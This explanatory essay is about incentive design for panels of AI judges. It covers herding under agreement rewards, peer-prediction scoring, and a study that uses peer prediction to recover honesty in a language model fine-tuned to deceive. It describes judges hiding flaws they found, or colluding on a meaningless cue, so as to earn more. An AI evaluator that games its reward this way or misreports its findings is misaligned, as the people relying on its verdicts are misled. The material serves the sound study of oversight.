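Song's fourth theorem extends the idea to bounded beliefs by combining the two rules. Under the same threat, member 1 looks at the most informative set of earlier verdicts available. The panel then follows its signal if it is very strong and the record otherwise. Accuracy can again come as close to 100% as desired if the number of verdicts that member 1 can see grows without limit, the cost is below a cutoff, and every panel is large enough.

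Members may also have a reason to look that doesn't depend on threats. If a correct joint verdict is worth more to each member in a larger panel, so is any information that helps the panel reach one. Suppose each member of a panel of m judges receives 2m for a correct verdict and m for a wrong one. Raising the chance of a correct verdict by ten percentage points is then worth 0.1 to a single judge and 0.6 to each member of a panel of six. Under the earlier payoff, a correct verdict is worth 1 more than a wrong one whatever the panel's size, so only the threat encourages members to look.

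### Which equilibrium to expect

All three theorems show that a good equilibrium exists, but the same payoffs allow many bad ones. Large panels could say "sound" every time, whatever the evidence. They would be right half the time, and the record would contain no information. They could also always give the verdict they think is less likely to be correct. Later panels would know to read the record in reverse, so with free observation and unbounded beliefs they would eventually learn the truth and almost always report the opposite.

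To choose among equilibria, Song uses risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer for members who are unsure what the others will do. The test compares what some members would each lose by switching from a unanimous "flawed" to "sound" with what the same members would each lose by switching from a unanimous "sound" to "flawed". "Flawed" risk-dominates "sound" if, whichever members switch, each of them loses at least as much in the first case as in the second.

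In a panel of six that thinks a flaw is 70% likely, with a payoff of 1 + 0.2m for a correct verdict, a member loses 1.4 by abandoning a unanimous "flawed" but only 0.6 by abandoning a unanimous "sound". Saying "flawed" is the better choice if at least two of the other five say it, whereas "sound" needs at least four. Song proves that members always lose more by abandoning a unanimous verdict when it is the likelier one. Agreeing on the likelier verdict also gives every member the highest expected payoff, so members who could talk beforehand would have a second reason to choose it.

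This removes the main devices that the theorems rely on. Panels no longer follow a strong signal when a stronger record points the other way. They also stop punishing a member who hasn't looked, because giving the more likely verdict is better for everyone. A designer could still announce Song's rules in advance, and no member would gain by breaking them alone, but the members would often gain by breaking them together.

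The table compares the outcomes. "Free" means every panel sees all earlier verdicts at no cost. "Costly" means members can pay to see a number of verdicts that grows without limit, at a cost low enough for the theorems to apply to large panels.

| Observation and private beliefs | Single judges | Best equilibrium for large panels | Risk-dominant equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, unbounded | full learning | full learning | full learning |
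| Free, bounded | wrong herds possible | as close to full learning as desired | same as single judges |
| Costly, unbounded | short of full learning | full learning | better than single judges if the stake grows with panel size |
| Costly, bounded | depends on the cost | as close to full learning as desired | better or worse than single judges |

When observation is free, each panel behaves like a single judge rewarded only for accuracy, so the payoff for agreement does not affect learning.

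With costly observation and unbounded beliefs, some of the benefit remains because members of larger panels can gain more from being right. If the reward in a panel of m judges is 2m for a correct verdict and m for a wrong one, and looking costs 0.3, long-run accuracy is 91% for single judges, 99% for panels of three and 99.75% for panels of six. Song concludes that larger panels learn better in general, but this requires the difference between the two rewards to grow with panel size, which the model's assumptions don't guarantee. If the reward is 1 + 0.2m for a correct verdict and 0.2m for a wrong one, accuracy stays at 91% for panels of every size.

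The payoff formula introduced at the start, (1 − λ) × accuracy + λ × agreement, makes the problem worse because a correct verdict earns only 1 − λ more than a wrong one. Increasing the weight on agreement therefore gives judges less reason to look. At λ = 0.5, even a judge with no idea of the answer would gain only 0.25 by learning the truth. If the effort of looking subtracts 0.3 from a judge's payoff, nobody looks, and accuracy drops from 91% to 75%.

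With costly observation and bounded beliefs, larger panels can help at first and then do harm. Suppose looking costs 0.9 and the payoffs are again 2m and m. In panels of two, members look only if their signal leaves them less than 55% sure, and long-run accuracy is 72%. In panels of three, they look unless they are more than 70% sure, and accuracy rises to 94.5%. In panels of four, even members with the strongest possible signal would pay to learn the truth. No panel is then certain to keep acting on its own evidence, so wrong herds can return. As panels grow further, the cost shrinks relative to the payoff, and the situation approaches free observation, where long-run accuracy was 75%.

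## When the same reward produces herding

The panels in the last section pooled their evidence before voting. When reviewers work blind and don't pool evidence, the same reward can have the opposite effect.

Suppose each of nine judges receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus 0.2 for every judge who gives the same verdict, including itself. All nine have seen that an earlier panel called the program sound, and each has also inspected the program alone. One judge has found something worrying and, given both the earlier verdict and its own evidence, thinks the program has only a 30% chance of being sound. It doesn't know what the other eight have found, but it expects each of them to repeat the earlier verdict with probability 0.9.

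If this judge says "sound", its expected reward is 0.3 for accuracy plus 0.2 × (1 + 8 × 0.9) = 1.64 for agreement, or 1.94 in total. If it says "flawed", its expected reward is 0.7 + 0.2 × (1 + 8 × 0.1) = 1.06. The judge therefore says "sound" and does not report what it found, although it would say "flawed" if it were rewarded only for accuracy.

Stronger evidence wouldn't change the judge's verdict. Even if it were certain of the flaw, its expected reward would be 1.64 for saying "sound" and 1.36 for saying "flawed". Once it thinks each of its eight peers is more than about 81% likely to follow the record, dissent has the lower expected reward whatever the evidence. If the nine judges had pooled their evidence and together reached the same 30%, a unanimous "flawed" would have given each an expected reward of 2.5, compared with 2.1 for a unanimous "sound".

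### How one close vote starts a herd

The figure of 0.9 was an assumption, but the payoff itself pushes expectations in that direction. In the unbounded case from earlier, a judge's own evidence can leave it with any probability of a flaw from 0 to 100%, all equally common. Suppose panels of nine now act in sequence, each seeing only the previous panel's verdicts. Members of the first panel have no record to follow, so if the others report their own evidence, each can do no better than to do the same. Each is then right 75% of the time.

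Suppose the first panel splits five to four in favour of "sound". Four verdicts on each side cancel out, leaving one for "sound", so the second panel starts from a 75% chance that the program is sound. If its members were rewarded only for accuracy, each would say "flawed" whenever its own evidence alone put the chance of a flaw above 75%.

When agreement is rewarded, following that rule no longer earns a member the most. A member whose own evidence points to a flaw with exactly 75% confidence considers the two verdicts equally likely to be right. But it expects each peer to say "sound" with probability 0.75, so its expected reward is 1.9 for "sound" and 1.1 for "flawed". As long as its peers keep to the 75% rule, it gains from dissenting only if its own evidence is stronger than 90%. The same reasoning applies to the other members. If they all require 90%, a member gains from dissenting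 only above 99.9%, and if they all require 99.9%, it never gains from dissenting.

All nine members therefore say "sound" whatever they have found. The third panel sees a unanimous vote and repeats it, as does every panel after that. A wider split in the first panel has the same effect. (The second panel could instead settle on "flawed" regardless of the record, but its verdicts would contain no new evidence in that case either.)

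The panels' accuracy therefore stays permanently at about 95%, the accuracy of the first panel's majority. Single judges in a line who are rewarded only for accuracy start lower, at 75%, but are more accurate than the panels from the sixteenth judge on.

### Why learning fails in the line

Song proves a general version of this result in Proposition 5 of the 2015 paper. Panels act one after another, each member has a private signal, and all members of a panel use the same strategy. If every panel is large enough, asymptotic learning fails in every such equilibrium, even when private beliefs are unbounded. With the payoff used here, seven members are enough, because being wrong in a group of seven yields 1.4 and being right alone yields 1.2.

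The proof starts by supposing that the panels learn. Late in the sequence, almost every member would then say "sound" whenever the program is sound. A member who sees a unanimous "sound" from the previous panel would expect each of its peers to say "sound" too, even if its own signal had convinced it that the program is flawed. A peer would need a very strong signal to dissent, and such signals are rare whether the program is flawed or not. The member therefore does better to say "sound" whatever its signal. The next panel faces the same choice, so every later panel says "sound" too.

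However, no signal in the model is conclusive, so a flawed program always has some chance of getting a unanimous "sound" at that late stage. The mistake would then be permanent, which contradicts the assumption that the panels learn. A more reliable record makes the problem worse because it gives each member more reason to expect the others to follow it.

Small panels are less vulnerable to herding. In a panel of three, a member who expects both peers to follow the record still gains by dissenting if it thinks the record has less than a 30% chance of being right. With unbounded beliefs, some members will always have evidence that strong.

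### What the published version adds

Most of Song's 2015 paper concerns panels that share their signals, and Proposition 5 appears near the end as a qualification. In the version published in 2020, Song and Zhang make private information within a panel the central case. They find that coordination motives inevitably lead to herding when observations are connected, even with unbounded private beliefs, but that asymptotic learning is possible when observations are separated.

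Song and Zhang also find that making private information public within each community eliminates herding. The 2015 paper assumes that members have already shared their evidence, so its results on rewarding agreement don't conflict with the later version's. The later version shows what can go wrong when members haven't shared their evidence, which makes it the better guide for blind reviewers.

Neither version rules out learning without shared signals. The proof of Proposition 5 relies on all members of a panel having seen the same earlier verdicts, which makes them predictable to one another. If they had seen different verdicts, the proof would not work as written.

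Song and Zhang also report that herding is less of a problem when agents choose whether to observe others and give up some reward to do so. The panels of nine suggest a possible reason. A member who has seen the record never dissents from it, however strong its own evidence. Without the record, a member's own evidence is its best guide to both the program and the other members' verdicts, so it votes on that evidence and adds new information to the panel. Suppose looking reduces a member's reward by 0.1 and the other eight members all look and follow the record. The ninth then does better not to look if it is more than 97% sure of its verdict, which is true of about one member in seventeen.

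### When agents report numbers

In these panels, the reward for agreement stops members from using their own evidence altogether. The effect is milder in Morris and Shin's model, where agents report numbers instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Let α be the precision of the public signal and β the precision of each private signal, where precision is one divided by the variance of the signal's error. If r is the weight on matching others, then in equilibrium

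weight on private signal = β(1 − r) / (α + β(1 − r))

An agent that cares only about accuracy has r = 0 and gives its private signal a weight of β/(α + β). The reward for matching has the same effect as multiplying the precision of the private signal by 1 − r. At r = 0.8, agents treat their own evidence as if it were one-fifth as precise as it is. If the private and public signals are equally precise, the private signal gets the weight of 1/6 mentioned at the start.

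The agents reach this result by much the same steps as the nine judges. An agent's best report is (1 − r) times its own estimate of the state plus r times the average report it expects from others. Suppose r = 0.8 and everyone begins with a weight of 0.5 on private evidence. An agent that anticipates this does best with a weight of 0.3. If everyone switches to 0.3, the best weight becomes 0.22, then about 0.19, and it continues to fall toward 1/6. The weight never reaches zero as long as r is below 1, because moving slightly toward one's own evidence improves accuracy a little and reduces agreement very little.

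The damage this does depends on whether someone uses one report or the average of several. The table gives mean squared errors when the public signal and each private signal would have an error of 1 on their own. The last column is the error of the average of nine reports from a large population of such agents.

| Case | Weight on private signal | Error of one report | Error of the average of nine |
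|---|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 1 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Public signal, r = 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Public signal, r = 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Public signal, r = 0.8 | 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Best weight for the average of nine | 9/10 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

Raising r from 0 to 0.8 makes a single report moderately worse but makes the average two and a half times as bad. Averaging the reports tends to cancel the errors in private signals, but not the error in the public signal, which all the reports share. Morris and Shin show that someone who wants an accurate average of n reports wants each agent to give its private signal a weight of nβ/(α + nβ), or 9/10 here. Even agents that care only about accuracy give it much less weight than that.

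The calculation assumes that errors in private signals are independent. Morris and Shin point out that real private signals probably draw on some of the same information, and averaging does not remove an error that the signals share.

### When public information still helps

Morris and Shin's best-known conclusion is that a more precise public signal can make agents less accurate on average, because they rely on it too much. This can happen only if r is above 0.5. Even at r = 0.75, where the effect arises most easily, private signals must be more than eight times as precise as the public one.

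Svensson, in *The Social Value of Public Information*, therefore argued that the model actually supports openness, because more public information is good except in very special circumstances, and agents do better with the public signal than without it if the two kinds of signal are equally precise. This holds for single reports in the table, where even the error of 0.72 at r = 0.8 is below 1. It doesn't hold for the average of nine reports, which has an error of 0.11 without the public signal and at least 0.28 once agents can see it and choose their own weights.

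In another reply, *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* finds that more public information always helps in Morris and Shin's model if agents reason through only a few steps. Agents that stop early in the sequence from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.22 neglect their own evidence less than the equilibrium predicts.

Murayama (2020) reports in *Social Value of Information in Networked Economies* that other economists traced the result to Morris and Shin's choice of payoff. Agreement has no value to the group as a whole under that payoff, but it does in Murayama's own model. In that model, better public information always benefits the agents if their coordination motives are equally strong once indirect motives to match their neighbours' neighbours are counted.

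It can do harm when those motives differ. In Murayama's example, Ann weakly wants to match Bob, while Bob and Carol strongly want to match each other. Ann and Bob know the state exactly, but Carol has only a noisy private signal. With no public signal, Ann can match both the state and Bob. When a noisy public signal arrives, Carol relies on it, and Bob moves toward it to match Carol, giving an answer he knows is wrong. Ann follows only part of the way, so she no longer matches Bob.

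Morris and Shin's payoff is the closer match for someone who runs a panel of judges, since agreement itself is of no use to that person. Murayama also considers an outside authority that cares only about how close actions are to the state, and finds that public information can hurt this authority if the agents want strongly enough to coordinate.

### When one objector is not enough

Sometimes an agent doesn't mind disagreeing with others but needs them in order to succeed. *Coordination and social learning* (Huang, 2018) studies attacks on a regime that may be weak, medium or strong. Two new players arrive in each period, and each decides whether to attack. A weak regime falls if either player attacks, a medium one falls only if both do, and a strong one never falls. A player who attacks gains 1 − c if the regime falls and loses c if it survives, while a player who stays out gets zero. Two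 monitors that can stop a system only if both raise the alarm would be in a similar position to the players facing a medium regime.

Players see the number of attackers in every earlier period, and each has a private signal that can be arbitrarily strong. A weak regime is certain to fall eventually, because a player with a strong enough signal will attack whatever the other does. But once a lone attack has failed, everyone knows that the regime isn't weak and that any successful attack needs two people. From then on, in every equilibrium, a medium regime has some chance of surviving forever.

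A player learns more from a private signal about the regime than about the other player. Someone with an extreme signal may be almost certain that the regime can fall, yet doubt that the other player has seen a signal strong enough to act on. Each period without an attack also makes later players more pessimistic. Once the shared belief that the regime is medium drops below a threshold, nobody attacks again, however strong their signals are.

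The threshold depends on how precise the signals are. When c = 0.5 and the gap between medium and strong regimes is one standard deviation of the signal noise, players attack only if the shared belief that the regime is medium is at least 70%. The threshold is 49% at two standard deviations and about 0.5% at four. With precise signals, a player who sees clear signs of a medium regime can be confident that the other player sees them too. Huang shows that if signals keep becoming more precise over time, the threshold drops to zero, and in some equilibria a medium regime is certain to fall.

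### Rewarding the accuracy of the group

A designer could reward each judge for the accuracy of the whole group instead of for agreement. *Herding with Collective Preferences* (Ali and Kartik, 2011) studies agents who act one after another, see all earlier actions and want the others to be right as well. In one of its examples, voters take turns voting and all gain if the better candidate wins. The paper's assumptions rule out any preference for conformity.

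Ali and Kartik prove that herding is an equilibrium even for such agents. In that equilibrium, each agent acts as if it cared only about its own accuracy, which produces the cascades described earlier. This happens even though an agent who sees that one more "sound" verdict will start a herd seems to have a good reason to say "flawed", so that later agents keep using their own evidence.

An agent gains nothing from false dissent in this equilibrium, because later agents would take it at face value. If the agent says "flawed" after finding evidence for "sound", it misleads them about its evidence. Once a herd has begun, even honest dissent has no effect, because the others expect everyone to follow the herd and therefore ignore any action that departs from it.

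If signals are more reliable in one state than the other, the herd can follow a minority. Suppose an inspection finds a problem in 60% of flawed programs and only 3% of sound ones, and that flawed and sound programs are equally common. If two judges say "sound" and the third says "flawed", the chance of a flaw is 77%, because finding a problem is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. A fourth judge that finds nothing would still put the chance of a flaw at 58%, so it says "flawed", and so does every later judge.

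Ali and Kartik describe only one equilibrium, and better ones sometimes exist. They cite Dekel and Piccione (2000), who show that some sequential elections have equilibria in which voters ignore earlier votes and the result is the same as if everyone had voted at once. In these equilibria, large electorates make good use of their members' information. A reward for group accuracy can therefore lead to either this outcome or a herd.

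## Paying for matching reports: rare errors and peer prediction

Judges that report at the same time, without seeing earlier verdicts, cannot copy one another, but a reward for agreement can still keep them from reporting what they find. Because most items are sound, a peer will probably pass any given item, so passing it too is the safest way to earn the reward.

### One judge finds a flaw

Suppose 10% of items are flawed. Each judge finds evidence of a flaw in 60% of the flawed items and, wrongly, in 5% of the sound ones. The judges' errors are independent given whether the item is flawed. In 1,000 items, a judge finds such evidence in 60 of the 100 flawed items and 45 of the 900 sound ones, so 60 of its 105 findings, or 57%, are correct.

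A judge rewarded only for accuracy flags the item, because it is more likely to be flawed (57%) than sound (43%). A judge rewarded only for agreement has to predict what an honest peer, one that reports its own evidence, will do. The peer flags a flawed item with probability 60% and a sound one with probability 5%, so the chance that it flags this item is 0.57 × 60% + 0.43 × 5%, or about 36%. The peer will probably pass the item, so this judge passes it too.

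If the peer reports honestly, the mixed payoff for flagging is (1 − λ) × 0.57 + λ × 0.36 and for passing is (1 − λ) × 0.43 + λ × 0.64, so flagging is better only when λ is below about 0.34. If the peer passes everything, the threshold falls to 0.125. Between those two values, honest reporting and passing everything are both equilibria.

| | Honest reports | Always pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one judge | 91.5% | 90% |
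| Agreement between two judges | 87% | 100% |
| Flaws caught by one judge | 60% | 0% |
| Flaws caught by at least one of three judges | 94% | 0% |

Judges that pass everything lose 1.5 points of accuracy but gain 13 points of agreement, so they earn more than honest judges whenever λ is above about 0.10. That includes most of the range where honest reporting is stable.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives the condition for honest reporting to be an equilibrium when judges are rewarded only for agreement. The condition is that whatever a judge has seen, its peer has most likely seen the same. A judge that finds nothing meets it, because its peer will also have found nothing 93% of the time. With these error rates, a judge that finds a flaw wouldn't meet it unless more than 27% of items were flawed. If each judge caught fewer than half of the flaws, no base rate would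 be high enough, because even a judge certain of a flaw would expect its peer to miss it.

### What a reward for matching brings out

Economists and computer scientists call this kind of reward "output agreement". The best-known case is the ESP game, in which two players see the same picture and score when they separately type the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, point out that a player who recognises a woodcock may still type "bird", because the other player may not know the species.

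They show that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which players give the right answer based on their common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. In the example of the rare flaw, each judge's evidence is private and only the 10% base rate is common knowledge, so the best verdict on that basis is to pass every item. If it were also common knowledge whether a program crashes on starting, the judges could flag the programs that crash. A reward for matching can therefore still get judges to report obvious flaws, but those are the flaws for which a panel is least needed.

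Judges paid to match each other can also ignore clear evidence of a flaw when flaws are common. In one of Waggoner and Chen's examples, adapted here to code review, 40% of programs are sound, 35% have a subtle flaw and 25% have a glaring one. Judge A can tell whether a program is flawed but not how badly. Judge B recognises glaring flaws but can't tell a subtle flaw from none. If B goes by its own evidence, it says "sound" unless the flaw is glaring. When A sees a flawed program, there is a 58% chance that the flaw is subtle, so A expects B to say "sound" and says the same. Since A now says "sound" about every program, B does best to do so too. Both judges therefore pass every program, although 60% are flawed and both judges are certain of the flaw when it is glaring.

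Asking for probabilities instead of verdicts doesn't help if the judges are rewarded only for being close to one another. In the rare-flaw example, a judge that finds evidence would honestly report a 57% chance of a flaw. If it expects its peer to report honestly, its best report is the average of what the peer might say, which is 24%. If it expects the peer to make the same adjustment, its best report falls to 14%, and repeating this reasoning lowers it to 11% and eventually to 10%, the base rate. Waggoner and Chen prove that this reasoning always ends at the estimate based on common knowledge when players report an average and are penalized by the squared distance between their reports. Reports also move toward common knowledge in Morris and Shin's model, but there the weight on accuracy stops them before they reach it.

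Two of their results apply to every scheme that scores reports without checking the answers. First, no such scheme can guarantee more than common knowledge unless the designer assumes something about what the judges know. Suppose one judge can recognise a flaw that none of its peers can see. The peers' reports are the same whether or not the flaw is there, so no payment based on those reports can make it strictly better for the judge to flag the item only when the flaw is there. Second, under very weak conditions, every such scheme has an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone's report is unrelated to the evidence.

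A designer can still hope to make the uninformative equilibria pay less than honest reporting, and much of the later work attempts this.

### Subtracting chance agreement

Peer prediction rules pay for a report according to its statistical relation to other people's reports, without using true answers. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) considers workers paid to check images for objectionable content, who could avoid the effort by declaring every image clean. If two workers agree on a single image, the payer can't tell whether they looked carefully or used this shortcut. With many images, the payer can estimate how often the two would agree by chance and subtract that from how often they actually agree.

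In the simplest version, two judges each earn 1 if their verdicts on a shared item match. They each lose 1 if one judge's verdict on a second item matches the other's verdict on a third. How often verdicts on different items match depends only on how often each judge flags items. Two judges that pass everything match both times and earn 1 − 1 = 0. Judges that flag at random also average zero, whatever rate they choose.

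The correction reverses the incentive in the example. An honest peer flags 10.5% of all items. When a judge finds evidence of a flaw and flags the item, its verdict matches the peer's with probability 36.4%, compared with 10.5% on an unrelated item, a difference of +0.26. If the judge passes the item instead, the probabilities are 63.6% and 89.5%, a difference of −0.26. Passing is still more likely than flagging to match the peer, but the score depends on the difference between the two probabilities. When the judge finds nothing, passing is worth +0.03 and flagging −0.03. If this score replaces the agreement term in the mixed payoff, both terms favour flagging when the judge finds evidence of a flaw, so honest reporting is the best reply to an honest peer at any λ.

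This works only if the judges don't know which items will serve which purpose. A judge that could recognise the shared items would pass those and flag some of the others.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. Their result allows judges to differ in skill and to use different strategies on different items. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give a shorter proof for yes-or-no verdicts that are positively correlated. The only other strategy that pays as much as honesty is for both judges to swap the labels, flagging exactly the items they think are sound. The proof needs only two judges and three items.

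Honest judges in the example earn an average of 0.054 per item. In general, the average is 2π(1 − π)J², where π is the share of flawed items and J is Youden's J, the measure that Collot and colleagues recommend for ranking judges. Here J is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. A designer who uses this score therefore rewards judges for the right quality, and can multiply the score by a constant to cover the cost of a careful inspection.

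But the score is small when flaws are rare, and it is also noisy, because on any one item it is 1, 0 or −1. With one comparison pair per shared item, an honest pair of judges needs about 360 shared items before its average is reliably above zero, in the sense of being two standard errors away. If only 1% of items were flawed, it would need about 20,000. (Averaging over many comparison pairs would reduce these numbers somewhat.)

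Verdicts on a finer scale cause a different problem. If judges rate severity from 1 to 5, a judge that gives a 2 should expect more 1s and 3s than usual from its peer, as well as more 2s. Two judges can then earn more by agreeing to report every 2 as a 1 than by reporting honestly. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another on 104 questions. The condition that rules out such merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more than three.

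The Correlated Agreement mechanism counts two reports as matching if that pair of ratings occurs together more often than chance would predict. A 2 and a 3 might then match, but a 1 and a 5 would not. No strategy pays more than honesty under this rule, and any strategy that ignores the evidence pays strictly less. The designer has to know which ratings are correlated, but can estimate this from the reports if there are enough items.

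### A cue that both judges can see

All these proofs assume that two judges have nothing in common on an item except their evidence about the state. Suppose instead that half of the programs begin with a licence notice, which is unrelated to whether they are flawed. Both judges flag every program with a notice and pass the rest. They match on every shared item and on half of the unrelated pairs, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 per item, about nine times the 0.054 that honest judges earn. Their verdicts are right half the time and contain no information about flaws.

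More accurate judges couldn't close the gap, because the payment depends on how evenly the verdicts divide the items. When 10% of items are flawed, even two judges that never make a mistake earn only 0.18. If a cue appeared in just 3% of programs, judges with the error rates in the example would earn slightly more by following it than by reporting honestly.

Honest reporting remains an equilibrium here. Because the notice carries no information about an honest judge's verdict, a judge earns zero if it switches to reporting the cue while its peer stays honest, or switches to honesty while its peer reports the cue. The rule therefore no longer gives the judges a reason to prefer the honest equilibrium, and so loses its advantage over simple output agreement.

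Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) make this objection in general form in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Each agent in their model can get a useful signal with effort or a useless one without it. A student marking another student's essay, for example, can read the argument or glance at the length and the grammar. Nearly every peer-prediction rule in the literature can be used without knowing how the signals are distributed. The paper shows that for any payment rule of this kind, there are settings in which every agent would earn more by reporting the useless signal.

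The rule bases payments only on the reports, whichever signal they came from. Take two signals that the rule can elicit, and suppose the useful one pays less. Judges then do better by reporting the other. If both pay the same, the useful signal is still the worse choice because of the effort it requires.

The theorem doesn't establish how often agents will find such a cue or settle on it. Gao and colleagues cite three experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports. Shnayder and colleagues accept the objection as a limit of their own model. Gao and colleagues propose checking some reports against trusted answers. For the peer-prediction rules they examine, they find that this approach needs fewer checks if unchecked reports earn a fixed amount than if those rules determine their pay.

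Changing the formula doesn't remove the problem. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) bases language models' rewards on the determinant of the table of their joint answers, and proves that truthful reporting maximizes the reward when peers are truthful. With two possible verdicts, the determinant is half the chance-corrected score, which makes it 0.027 for the honest judges and 0.25 for the judges that report the licence notice. Since the reward is proportional to the square of the determinant, the judges that report the notice receive about 84 times as much as the honest judges.

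### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

Counting matches works for verdicts but not for a page of reasoning, because two models almost never write the same page. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use prediction instead. Several models answer a question. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without any help and then after reading another model's answer. The score of the answer that the expert has read is

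log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

where the source is the model being scored and the target is the model whose answer the expert predicts. Every model takes both roles in turn, and its score adds up the results over all targets and experts. An answer earns a lot if it makes the others' answers much less surprising.

In the flaw example, with an expert that knows the error rates, a judge that has found a flaw scores an average of +0.24 for flagging the item and −0.10 for passing it. So the log score restores the incentive to flag, as the chance correction did.

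In their first theorem, adapted from earlier work by Schoenebeck and Yu, Qiu and colleagues show that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The argument relies on a standard fact of information theory, that altering a model's answer cannot increase the information it contains about the other models' answers.

The theorem assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, and that each participant has exactly one private answer. Honest reporting means giving that answer, whether or not it is correct. A second theorem doesn't assume common beliefs. It shows that honest reporting is approximately an equilibrium if participants and experts are drawn independently from the same varied population and there are enough of them. Neither theorem covers models that coordinate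 to deceive.

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour), by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer whichever had the higher peer-prediction score. Four copies of the same model wrote the answers, one of them under instructions to deceive, and the only expert had 135 million parameters. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the training did not use the correct answers. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on an AI judge's direct ratings recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

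In separate tests, Qiu and colleagues compared how well the two methods told honest answers from deceptive ones. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the models were over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the case alone relies more on witnesses, so a misleading witness does more harm to that juror's predictions and gets a lower score.

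The same mechanism may explain a less welcome result in their appendix. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
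| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues note that a correlation between a continuous score and a yes-or-no fact is always low, and that averages by subject give a much higher correlation of 0.50. That explains why the correlations are small, but not why the correlation turns negative with the largest expert. The results also vary by subject, with correlations of about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, nearly zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. On this evidence, the method suits cases where the only available overseer is much weaker than the models it assesses. Someone with a capable judge would do better to ask it directly.

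The pattern is not perfectly regular either. When Qiu and colleagues paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. A larger gap in size did not always help. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small.

The score might only measure resemblance to an honest majority. Qiu and colleagues tested this with models from different families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and small experts still did well. But in another test, with four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one copy deceived and higher when two or three did. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two copies deceived, and the results were mixed when three did.

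Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, also have an AI overseer judge information instead of quality. The overseer estimates how much two responses reveal about each other, using total variation distance, which for two verdicts is equivalent to the chance-corrected score. When the responses had been altered to fool the overseer, the method still separated good from bad with a score between 0.70 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some other methods scored close to chance.

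### When honest judges share a mistake

In the licence notice case, the judges ignored their evidence. Honest judges can produce the same effect if something misleads them all. Shared errors are common among AI judges. Kohli found that all nine models on a panel were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

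Suppose a harmless coding pattern appears in 10% of sound programs and makes both judges flag them, with everything else as before. Each judge's accuracy falls from 91.5% to 83%, but its chance-corrected score rises from 0.054 to 0.18 because the two judges now match on many more flags. The payment therefore discourages them from correcting the mistake. If one judge learns that the pattern is harmless and stops flagging it, that judge's score falls to 0.045. If both do, each score falls back to 0.054.

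Shared blind spots have a similar effect. Suppose each judge still catches 60% of flaws, but both catch the same 60% and miss the same 40%. Each judge is as accurate as before. Their score nearly doubles, from 0.054 to 0.10, even though together they catch only 60% of flaws, compared with 84% for two judges with independent errors. A designer who used the score to choose a panel would pick this pair over the independent one, although its second judge catches no flaws that the first misses.

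If one of them later becomes able to see the hidden flaws, it earns −0.105 for flagging an item that has one and +0.105 for passing it, because its peer never flags these items. Waggoner and Chen's better-informed judge faces the same incentive, and the chance correction does not remove it.

None of this contradicts the theorems. Under them, a judge does best to report its own answer if the others report theirs, and a shared mistake is part of each judge's own answer. In the coding-pattern example, the judge that recognizes the mistake can report either its first reaction or its corrected view, but the theorems of Qiu and colleagues assume it has only one answer. When it has two, Gao and colleagues' objection applies, and the judge earns more by reporting whichever answer its peers are more likely to share.

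The log score has the same weakness. In Qiu and colleagues' set-up, the expert sees the target's answers to three other questions both times it predicts the target's answer, so the target's usual style should add little to the source's score. But if the source and target make the same error on the current question, the source's answer helps the expert predict the target's, which raises the source's score.

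A designer who knows what the judges have in common can correct for it. Suppose two judges flag every program that has a licence notice. If these programs are compared only with each other, the judges match as often on unrelated programs as on shared ones, and earn zero. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) applies this idea to crowd workers who may copy answers from a language model. It measures what one worker's answers reveal about another's beyond what a sample of the model's answers already reveals.

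The adjustment removes only the part of the overlap that the sample captures. On a set of preference labels, the same work conditioned on one sample from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, then measured how much a second sample from that model still overlapped with an answer from each of five models. In every case, the remaining overlap was above the 0.05 that random answers produced.

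## How an AI evaluator's payoff differs from a person's

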